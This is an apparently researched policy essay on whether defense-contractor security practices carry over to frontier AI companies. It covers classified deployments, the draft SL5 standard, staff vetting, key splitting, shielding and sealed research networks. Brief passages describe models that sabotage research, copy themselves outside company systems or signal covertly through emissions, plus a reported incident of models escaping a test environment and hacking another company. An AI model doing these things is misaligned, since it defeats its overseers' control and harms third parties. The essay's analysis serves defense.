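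Starshield, the separate government business, builds some of its own satellites, but its communications service mostly uses Starlink's. In December 2024, the Pentagon paid to connect 2,500 Starlink terminals already in Ukraine to Starshield, on top of 500 it had connected earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). Encryption keeps the two services separate. The sender's equipment scrambles a message before sending it, the satellites relay it without being able to read it, and the recipient unscrambles it with a secret key. The Pentagon can therefore use a commercial network without keeping the whole network secret.

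Encryption doesn't determine who can turn the service off. In October 2026, Ukraine said that SpaceX had restricted its military-grade service and hampered Ukrainian drone strikes and air defenses. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military or the president decides any limits. He said SpaceX controls Starlink and doesn't allow its use for offensive military action. So the Pentagon can buy a service with different rules from the public one, but that service still depends on satellites that SpaceX runs.

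The secrets in Starshield are mainly the government's messages, keys and special equipment, which SpaceX adds to a network it already sells. A household in Kenya can use Starlink without learning anything about them. An AI company can protect its government customers' data in the same way, but its most valuable secret is the weights of the model it sells. SpaceX now has this problem too, because it absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026.

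### AI on classified clouds

In 2014, Amazon opened a cloud for the CIA in data centers cut off from outside networks, or "air-gapped". Microsoft, Google and Oracle have since built air-gapped clouds for the government too. These clouds offer much of the same software as the companies' public ones, but cleared staff run them, and new software gets in only after checks. The air gap protects the customer's data, but it does little to protect Amazon's own software secrets, because Amazon also runs much of that software in its public cloud.

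AI models reached classified networks through these clouds. Claude got there through a 2024 deal with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company was the first frontier developer on classified networks and the first at the national laboratories. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic also made custom models for national security agencies that refuse less often when users give them classified material.

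The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* later named eight companies that would provide AI on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the agreements cover networks for Secret data and for the most highly classified systems, but that some companies had not yet settled their contracts. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Claude to other models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in an interview (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). That took little more than half a year, which is faster than the Navy could change submarine builders.

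A model on a classified network doesn't have to learn any secrets in training. German describes systems that keep secret documents in separate libraries. When an analyst who works on Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software

1. searches only the library that she is cleared to use,
2. sends the relevant passages to the model along with her question,
3. shows her the model's answer, and
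4. often erases the exchange when the session ends.

If she asks about spies in China, the software finds nothing because her library has no reports about them. This restores need-to-know for the documents, even though the model can't apply it to the information it was trained on. If the Pentagon instead trained one model on every agency's secrets, as it has reportedly discussed, a user might be able to extract any of them with a well-chosen question.

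The arrangement also changes who controls the model. Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy told a court that the company has no remote kill switch, that its staff can't log in to change or disable Claude on military systems, and that it needs the government's approval to update the model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). If so, Claude on a classified network is more like a delivered weapon than a hosted service, and the Pentagon already had much of the protection it needed against a sudden shutdown. The Pentagon still couldn't see everything the company had trained the model to do. Judge Katsas said at the hearing that, even leaving a kill switch aside, "The model is unpredictable," quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

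National laboratories use commercial models too. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. The laboratories keep classified nuclear weapons systems on closed networks, but they often do much of their AI work, such as preparing data and training scientific models, on less restricted systems. A spy looking for an AI company's secrets on those systems might also find information related to nuclear weapons. The government might then mistake commercial espionage for preparation to attack its nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully.

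Separate systems also tend to fall behind. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that a custom version of ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It launched on August 31, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Between the announcement and the launch, OpenAI released three new main models. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's platform didn't let him connect AI to his email or build agents. But the War Department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so his experience may not be typical.

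### How encryption controls gave way

Until 1996, US law treated most strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a license to export it. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. An attacker who tries every key of *n* bits needs up to

2ⁿ

guesses. Companies such as Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys at home and a weaker one with 40-bit keys abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 computers. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take 2⁸⁸ times as long as trying every 40-bit key, or about 3 × 10²⁶ times.

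Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy elsewhere. They were able to because the best encryption methods were public, so programmers abroad could write their own software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. The developers of PGP, an American encryption program, also published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

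American companies complained that they were losing sales, and online shopping needed encryption that worked across borders. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's looser rules. In January 2000, new rules let companies export mass-market products with encryption keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time government review.

Weak export-grade encryption remained in software after the government relaxed its export policy. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it, so a rule aimed at foreigners had also made Americans less safe. The government still required licenses for sales to embargoed countries, and the National Security Agency kept some of its own military encryption methods classified.

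Controls on encryption failed where the technology was already public and foreign companies could supply it. Frontier model weights are secret, and a company can withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June 2026, whereas nobody could withdraw PGP after people had downloaded it. The encryption controls of the 1990s are a better guide to open-weight models. Once a foreign open-weight model has a given ability, restricting American models with the same ability will mostly send customers to other suppliers.

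### Securing part of a company

All of these companies except the sellers of ordinary encryption separated what they protected from what they sold. The NISP allows this separation, and even lets a cleared subsidiary have an uncleared parent if the parent formally excludes itself from classified matters. An AI company could therefore follow defense rules in a government division or a weapons-related project without applying them to everyone who works on its chatbot.

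In these cases, security depends more on how much of the secret a customer can learn from the product than on whether the company keeps the machine and sells only its output. Urenco and the cloud companies keep the machine, but GE sold it.

| Product on sale | What the protection covers | What a customer can learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| CFM56 engine | Methods of designing and making the core | Some, after years of work |
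| Enriched uranium | Centrifuges and their designs | Almost nothing |
| Starlink internet access | Military messages, keys and equipment | Almost nothing |
| Public cloud services | Data in the sealed regions | Almost nothing |
| Encryption software in the 1990s | Strong encryption, whose methods were mostly public | Nearly everything |
| Hosted AI model | Weights and training methods | Some of the model's abilities, through distillation |

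By this measure, a hosted AI model falls between Urenco's uranium and GE's engine, although distilling a model takes much less time than China needed to build a fighter engine.

Distillation is a little like buying reactor fuel and enriching it further. More than half the work of making weapons-grade uranium goes into enriching it to the level of reactor fuel, so a buyer with its own centrifuges would have a large head start, just as a distiller with its own chips does. International inspectors try to prevent this by tracking the fuel after the sale, but nobody can track a model's answers, because a customer can copy them without using them up.

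AI also fits poorly with the division between public and government customers. Starshield's secrets aren't in a household's Starlink terminal, but a government version of Claude probably shares most of its abilities with the public one, so a thief can take whichever copy is easier to reach. If a company has *n* equally exposed copies and each has an independent chance *p* of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one is

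1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 copies and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 18 percent. Perfect security for one copy on a classified network would lower that only to about 17 percent.

The Pentagon could avoid the overlap by paying for a frontier model that nobody else may use. But Vincent quotes Michael as saying that the leading company changes "every month" or perhaps every week, which is why he wants several suppliers. An exclusive model would soon fall behind unless the Pentagon kept paying for new ones, and the Pentagon would no longer share the cost with hundreds of millions of other customers.

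A better dividing line for protecting weights is between the models a company sells and the models it keeps for itself. ETC suggests how this might work, because the people who design the centrifuges work in a separate, tightly controlled organization and the sellers don't have access to its secrets. But with each release, an AI company organized this way would still send a set of weights from that organization to the many data centers that serve the public, while ETC's centrifuges go to only a handful of guarded plants.

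## Which defense practices carry over to staff, buildings and suppliers

A spy who wants an AI model's weights might bribe an engineer, bug an office or tamper with a chip before delivery. Lockheed faces the same kinds of attack, and the ways it protects itself depend little on who buys its aircraft. AI companies should therefore find it easier to copy defense contractors' practices for staff, buildings and suppliers than their rules about customers or publication.

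The best evidence on how well these practices fit is the draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded a year earlier. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators worked on the technical side. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who may not endorse all of the draft. The standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of public knowledge.

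### What the draft borrows from government

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls from which NIST derived the shorter list that defense contractors follow. Many controls in the catalog have blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one control limits unescorted access to a facility to people who meet a criterion the organization chooses. The draft keeps NIST's wording, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so a company that already uses the catalog can see what SL5 would add.

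For buildings, the draft adapts ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. It replaces classified information with protected AI models and secrets, and government clearances with the company's own sensitivity levels. The company's chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government official, accredits the room.

The change of accreditor is the most worrying of these changes. A security officer who fails a room may delay a project that the officer's employer is eager to start. The company also has too little reason to be strict, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Thiergart and colleagues consider it an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An outside accreditor would largely solve this problem without changing anything else in the room.

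Existing standards also leave gaps. Mitch and colleagues checked whether five sets of standards and guidance, including NIST SP 800-53 and the payment card industry's rules, covered 126 measures that an earlier RAND report had recommended for SL2 through SL4. They found no explicit standard for several important measures, such as monitoring how people and software interact with the weights, regularly trying to steal the weights as a test, and vetting investors. Many of the gaps involve new techniques, but investor vetting is an old practice that the NISP has rules for. The NISP was not one of the five sources, so a company could follow all five and still miss investor vetting.

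The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to operate at SL5 now. In May 2025, Thiergart described the project's goal as three years or, ideally, less. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

### Vetting the staff

Requiring formal security clearances for all research staff would not work at AI companies. The government investigates and clears people for classified work, which most AI researchers don't do. Clearances are also almost always limited to US citizens, and Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent, but the loss would still be large.

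The draft instead assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems.

| Level | What the company asks of the employee |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A background questionnaire, a standard nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Also reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
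| 5 | Also special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. The questionnaire is modeled on the SF-86, the long form that clearance applicants fill in, but the company can check the answers only against sources that private employers can legally use. If an applicant hides a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer, the government may have a record of it, but the company almost certainly doesn't.

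Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest approximation of security clearances that private companies can feasibly use, but they doubt it is enough against the attackers they have in mind. They think companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help vet AI company staff. It could give full clearances to people in sensitive jobs even if their company has no federal contract, but only to citizens. It could investigate people without clearing them and leave the decision to the company, which could include foreigners but would need new legal authority. Or the company could submit names for the government to check against its databases and get back a pass or fail. Chemical plants used to do this, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to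 terrorism.

The pass-or-fail check would be the easiest to run, but it would mostly catch people the government already suspects. A foreign intelligence service can recruit someone with a clean record, or approach an employee years after the check. The full investigation would catch more, but the agency that does it already has a backlog.

The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026 makes some government help more likely. According to Just Security, it directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one option.

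Government help could also get around disclosure rules in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. A company there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show an applicant its counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. The applicant then couldn't correct a mistake in the file, so the arrangement would need an appeal process like the one for clearances.

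The arms export rules offer a better test for foreign researchers than citizenship. In certain cases, they let a company screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents. A Chinese-born researcher who has cut such ties could pass such a test, and an American with secret debts to a foreign businessman might fail it. But the rules still deny licenses for Chinese nationals, so a company would have to keep those employees away from work likely to produce controlled weapons data.

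Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that two federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff, and cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for exceptions to employment law. Nuclear plants are a good model because private companies own them and the rules cover ordinary commercial work. Vetting can carry over to AI companies, but only with tests that don't depend on citizenship and with some access to government records.

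### Compartments and two-person approval

Compartments work when a company can divide a job so that few people need the whole secret. This works well for model weights, because most researchers need to use a model but not to copy its weights. Under the draft, a company would keep the weights in enclaves, isolated parts of the network where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Researchers could send requests to the model from outside the enclave.

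Training methods are harder to divide. A RAND report on protecting them notes that they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Still, companies can limit who hears about them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

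If 1,000 people know a method and each is equally likely to leak it, restricting it to 50 cuts the expected number of leaks by 95 percent. But the other 950 then can't improve the method or warn colleagues that they have already tried something similar. A company should therefore probably compartmentalize the detailed recipe for its next model but let general ideas circulate, since rivals will soon discover those anyway.

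Two-person approval is practical only when the dangerous actions are rare. An AI company can't have two people approve every answer to a customer, but its staff seldom need to copy a model's weights or change the rules that protect them. The draft requires two authorized people for such actions, at least one of whom must be at sensitivity level 5.

A company can enforce this with mathematics. Suppose the weights are encrypted with a key *k*, which is a string of bits. A computer generates a random string *r* of the same length. It gives *r* to one employee and

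*k* ⊕ *r*

to the other, where ⊕ means flipping each bit of *k* wherever *r* has a 1. Either string alone looks random and reveals nothing about the key. Combining them flips the same bits back:

(*k* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *r* = *k*.

If access to the weights requires two employees, a spy would have to corrupt or trick both of them, or steal the key while it is in use. Anthropic said in 2025 that it already required two people to authorize access to its weights, which is good evidence that a company that sells to a mass market can use this practice.

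Aschenbrenner's proposal to have several people approve any code before it runs would be much more disruptive, because AI researchers constantly run new experiments. The draft requires strict approval only for code inside the enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, researchers and AI models can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments with few privileges.

### Watching for insiders

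To monitor for insider threats, a company must be able to see what its staff are doing and be legally allowed to look. AI companies easily meet the first condition, because most of the work happens on their computers. The monitoring in the draft ranges from periodic criminal-record checks for ordinary staff to close tracking of what people near the weights do. The draft also calls for the security, legal and human resources departments to share information, since a bitter dispute with a manager can precede a theft.

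Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy laws or Illinois's law on biometric data such as fingerprints.

Even a good alarm will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies. Its monitoring flags four of the spies and 2 percent of the honest staff, about 100 people. The chance that a flagged employee is a spy is then

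4 / (4 + 100),

or about 4 percent. These numbers are invented, but real spies are also rare. A company should treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, and perhaps to suspend someone's access for a few days, but seldom as grounds for dismissal.

Unlike shipyards, AI companies may also face insider threats from their own models. Thiergart and colleagues include models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves outside the company's systems, although this version of the draft has no measures specific to this threat. Background checks and interviews are useless against a model, but restricted access still works, and so does two-person approval if both approvers are human. Just Security recommends that companies log employees' questions to internal models and the models' answers. An ordinary log of which files someone opened would not capture a sensitive answer that a model produced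 and that was never in a file.

### Rooms and radio waves

Secure rooms suit AI research better than they suit a public chatbot, because a company can bring a few hundred researchers into protected offices but not its customers. The draft requires a protected room for every computer with network access to the protected models, including researchers' desktops, so nobody could do this work on a laptop at home.

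The room must have continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and an entrance with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. It can have windows only if safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are in approved containers, or within five if they are not. Running servers would presumably fall under the five-minute rule. How much of ICD 705 a company needs depends on which threats it is worried about. Soundproofing, for example, helps a lot with protecting conversations about how to train the next model, but does little for a file of weights.

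Staffing could be a bigger obstacle than construction. Only people at sensitivity level 5 may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping two people in a room around the clock takes

2 × 168 / 40 = 8.4

full-time employees, or about ten after holidays and sick leave. A company with one protected site could manage this easily. With 20 sites it would need about 200 people at the highest level of trust, which defeats much of the purpose of keeping that group small. Secure rooms therefore carry over to a few research sites but not to a worldwide service.

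Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio waves, which a spy nearby can sometimes record and decode. The government's protections against this go by the code name TEMPEST. The draft requires shielded rooms and, for systems that process protected models, shielded cabinets that reduce emissions by 100 decibels. If *P*₁ is the power of a signal without the shield and *P*₂ its power with the shield, the reduction in decibels is

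10 log₁₀(*P*₁ / *P*₂).

A reduction of 100 decibels leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power. In open air, where power falls with the square of the distance, a spy would have to move 100,000 times farther away for the signal to weaken as much.

Weights are a poor target for this kind of spying because there are so many of them. If a spy could pick up 1,000 bits per second, recording a 1.4-terabyte model would take about 350 years. But recording a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, and a spy with an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could vary a computer's emissions to send secret messages. Researchers have built malware that does this on ordinary computers.

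AI companies can use the same shielding as defense contractors if they plan for it before construction. They may not need all of it, and the draft leaves open whether the cabinets must meet the full government specification or only a weaker one.

### Chips, data and other supplies

Defense contractors pass security duties down to their suppliers and inspect what they receive. The draft proposes that AI companies do the same. They would keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance, put security terms in contracts, and check critical parts with techniques such as X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, they would also test a sample to confirm that the security features work.

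These checks are practical, but they work best when a buyer can switch suppliers. Few firms design leading AI chips, and most depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so an AI company can't simply reject a chip supplier that refuses its terms. It also has to request security features years in advance, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. It has more choice with other equipment, such as encryption devices. The draft requires two of these, from different makers, in series on each link between protected sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

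Defense contractors can also get hardware that private buyers normally can't, including chips from the Pentagon's trusted suppliers and encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency. The government could give AI companies the same access without imposing any regulations.

Supplier checks carry over to hardware, but training data fits defense practice worse than any other supply. A submarine builder knows who made each valve, while an AI company may train on billions of web pages written by unknown people. An attacker could plant text that teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. The draft requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area, scan it automatically and have people review what the scanner flags. But the draft acknowledges that the best detection methods are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so securing data will take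 methods that researchers have yet to develop.

### Investors

Review for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) works when a company has few enough foreign ties to cut or isolate, but frontier AI companies have many. Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and OpenAI's include Japan's SoftBank and an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Both companies also earn a lot from foreign customers, so reducing foreign income does not work as a remedy.

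The rest of the review is still useful. A company can find out which investors may appoint a director, see technical information or block a decision, and it can remove those rights without returning the money. Urenco's experience suggests that foreign income is much less dangerous when it comes from thousands of customers with no say in the company. A review should also look for any single foreign customer or investor that provides a large share of the money, because it could have influence without a vote.

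The SL5 draft has no control for foreign ownership among the AI company's own investors, though the NIST text it builds on mentions foreign ownership in reviews of suppliers. An AI company would have to borrow such a control from the NISP, leaving out the NISP's limits on foreign income.

### Reports and briefings

Incident reporting carries over easily if the company can detect a break-in and has somewhere to report it. The Pentagon's 72-hour reporting rule protects the Pentagon's information, so it doesn't generally cover a theft of commercial model weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a model and only studied it, the developer would not have to report the theft under that law.

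Two proposals, neither of which is law, would go further. Mitch and colleagues propose a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious security incidents and a quarterly report on lesser ones. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a Commerce Department official, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The reporting duty would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

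*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields, who ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. Some of the paper's researchers work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, but this ranking does little to favor its business.

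AI companies would also have to report incidents that defense rules don't anticipate. A contractor normally reports attacks on its own systems. When Representative Sara Jacobs introduced an outline of another bill, she complained that companies' "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The developer may be the first to know about such an attack.

The government also has to share information with companies. A counterintelligence briefing is useful only if the government knows something the company doesn't and can tell the people who need it. Industry experts interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that government information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. One said the government shared too much technical data that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help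 executives decide how much to spend.

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state is sending fake job offers to AI engineers. It could write a short unclassified summary that leaves out how it got the information. One lead agency would send this to all the AI companies, which would search their email for similar messages and report back even if they found none. The lead agency would combine the replies, remove the companies' names and send them to the intelligence analysts. Employees with security clearances could learn more, but they might be unable to tell the colleague who had received one of the offers.

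Google and Microsoft already receive classified intelligence, so sharing it works with companies that serve mass markets. NSPM-11's partnerships could give the newer companies a way to receive it too.

The government could also test a company's defenses by attacking them. Federal testers can use classified knowledge of how foreign states operate, and their tests can run longer than typical commercial ones. Mitch and colleagues describe one team that spent eight months testing a civilian agency. But federal teams are understaffed, and an AI company may not want government hackers to see its secrets. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises where the testers work openly with the company's security staff.

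### Inspectors who stay

Resident inspection is more typical of nuclear power than of defense security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each operating plant. The Pentagon also keeps staff at major factories and shipyards, but they mostly monitor quality, cost and progress. The officials who check how contractors protect secrets usually visit rather than work on site.

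Congress is considering something similar for AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act in November, with safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Hiring verifiers may bring in more expertise, but a verifier that depends on the company for its fees has a reason to be lenient.

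A resident inspector would suit the pace of AI better than an annual visitor. A company that releases a major model every eight weeks would release about six between annual reviews. An inspector at a reactor can look at pumps and gauges, but the evidence at an AI company is mostly in logs and code, and the chips may be in another state. The inspector would therefore need access to those systems more than a desk in the office. That access would also make the inspector a target for spies, so the government would have to vet its inspectors as strictly as the company vets its engineers.

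Inspectors also need to understand what they inspect, and the government would have to compete for them with some of the best-paying employers in the country. Resident inspection could work for AI companies, but it would need new legislation and a different kind of inspector.

| Practice | What it depends on | Do AI companies meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal clearances for all research staff | Citizens whom the government will investigate | No | Fails |
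| Graduated staff vetting | Access to reliable records | Partly | Must change |
| Compartments for weights | Few people who need to copy the file | Yes | Carries over |
| Compartments for methods | Research that divides into parts | Partly | Must change |
| Two-person approval | Dangerous actions that are rare | Yes, for access to weights | Carries over |
| Insider-threat monitoring | Visible work and legal permission | Mostly | Carries over, with AI models added |
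| Secure rooms | Secrets in a few known places | Only for internal research | Carries over there, fails for the public service |
| Shielding | Plans made before construction | Yes, at new sites | Carries over |
| Supplier checks | Known suppliers that accept terms | For most hardware, not for web data | Carries over for hardware, must change for data |
| FOCI review | Foreign ties that the company can cut | For voting and information rights, not for income | Must change |
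| Incident reporting | Detection and an agency that will act | Partly | Carries over, but needs a law |
| Counterintelligence briefings | Useful intelligence that staff may hear | Partly | Carries over |
| Resident inspectors | Legal authority and evidence an inspector can see | Not yet | Must change |

### What companies have adopted

Little is publicly known about companies' security, partly because details would help attackers. Mitch and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that some AI companies had begun stricter vetting, with few specifics. The Financial Times report on OpenAI also described fingerprint scanners and computers kept offline. These measures and Anthropic's two-person rule show that companies will adopt some defense practices voluntarily, but they cover far less than the whole draft.

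Public commitments have also been weaker than the task force's goal. Nevo noted in 2025 that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. But Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program she advises.

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders, compromised supplies and theft. These requirements apply through contracts, so a company can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon. The intelligence authorization measure mainly calls for consultation. It directs the Director of National Intelligence to work with AI developers, researchers and other agencies,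 according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances.

Companies that wait for a mandate may be unable to make the six-month switch to SL5, because a secure room can take one to two years to build and accredit, and new security features in chips take longer. A company that wants to be able to switch in 2028 would have to commit to buildings and chip designs soon, before it knows whether it will need them.

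## Whether a sealed research network rescues the comparison

An AI company could apply defense-grade security only to its unreleased models and research, and leave its public service outside. This is probably the best reply to the differences between AI companies and defense contractors, because most of those differences come from selling to the public. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI company's most valuable secrets are its unreleased models and the research behind them.
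2. Nobody outside the company needs to use them.
3. The company can develop them on a closed network at an acceptable pace.

If all three are true, part of an AI company resembles a submarine builder closely enough for defense security to fit it.

The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for the first premise. It says that most attention goes to public models like ChatGPT, while the real risk to the United States is the theft of models that companies are still developing or using internally. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) also gave priority to protecting unreleased weights, two years before the SL5 draft turned the idea into a detailed design.

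### The design

Thiergart and colleagues would put training, research and staff use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. The network could span several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, if each building met the draft's rules for secure rooms and encrypted its links to the others. No part of it would be publicly accessible, so a spy would have no login page to attack, and someone trying to distill the models could not open an account.

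The enclaves that hold the weights are inside this network. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two of them directly. Training, inference and any other work that involves the weights happen inside an enclave. Most other work, including running less sensitive models, happens in the outer part of the network.

Suppose a researcher in a protected office wants to test a new training method. She asks the strongest model for a plan. The model sends a page of text out of the enclave, and a weaker model in the outer network writes and runs the code. Because so little data leaves the enclave, the company can set a very low cap on outgoing traffic.

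The air gap would also make some ordinary mistakes harmless. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). If those models had been on a sealed network, an outsider who found the leaked credentials could not have used them to connect.

The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, the economic value of the best models comes increasingly from the research they do inside the company rather than from sales to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models, also lists automated AI research among the high-value internal uses. AI Frontiers adds a competitive motive for keeping such a model internal, since selling it gives rivals the same tool.

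### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

AI Frontiers reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months inside the companies that develop them before release. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition, but customers would not get it for months.

Companies rarely disclose when a model first became useful to them, so outsiders have to estimate from scattered dates how long a company had a model before the public did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on August 7, 2026, that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI confirmed this on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and released the model two days later, so Astra was good enough to worry its developers at least 27 days before customers could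 use it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before it sold a model of that class to the public.

Some models never reach customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

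Companies also use their models on a larger scale than most customers can. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A thief who stole the weights would not gain all of OpenAI's internal advantage without enough chips to run that many agents.

A lead of a few months limits how much a thief can gain. Suppose a company seals each new model for *a* months and a foreign state steals it on the day of release. If the state's own best model is *g* months behind the company's, then after the theft the state is behind by

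min(*a*, *g*) months.

If each new model stays sealed for three months before release, a state that starts six months behind and steals every model on its release day can cut the gap only to three months. Without the seal, it could steal the newest model as soon as it was trained and close the gap completely. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead would let the newest model complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the stolen one could.

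The first premise is therefore roughly right if the main worry is a race to build the best AI. It is weaker if the worry is that a thief will use a model to attack hospitals or power companies, because a released model may be good enough for that.

### Staff, testers and selected customers

OpenAI's current practice is a useful test of the second premise. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table uses the details in 日本時事新聞 and adds where the SL5 draft would put a model that needs SL5 protection. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

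| Stage | What the model can reach at OpenAI | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Place in the SL5 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Sealed network |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Sealed network |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Outside |

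OpenAI moves a new model out of its most isolated environment before release, earlier than the SL5 draft would. Once staff start using the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Isolation therefore protects the model for only part of its time inside the company.

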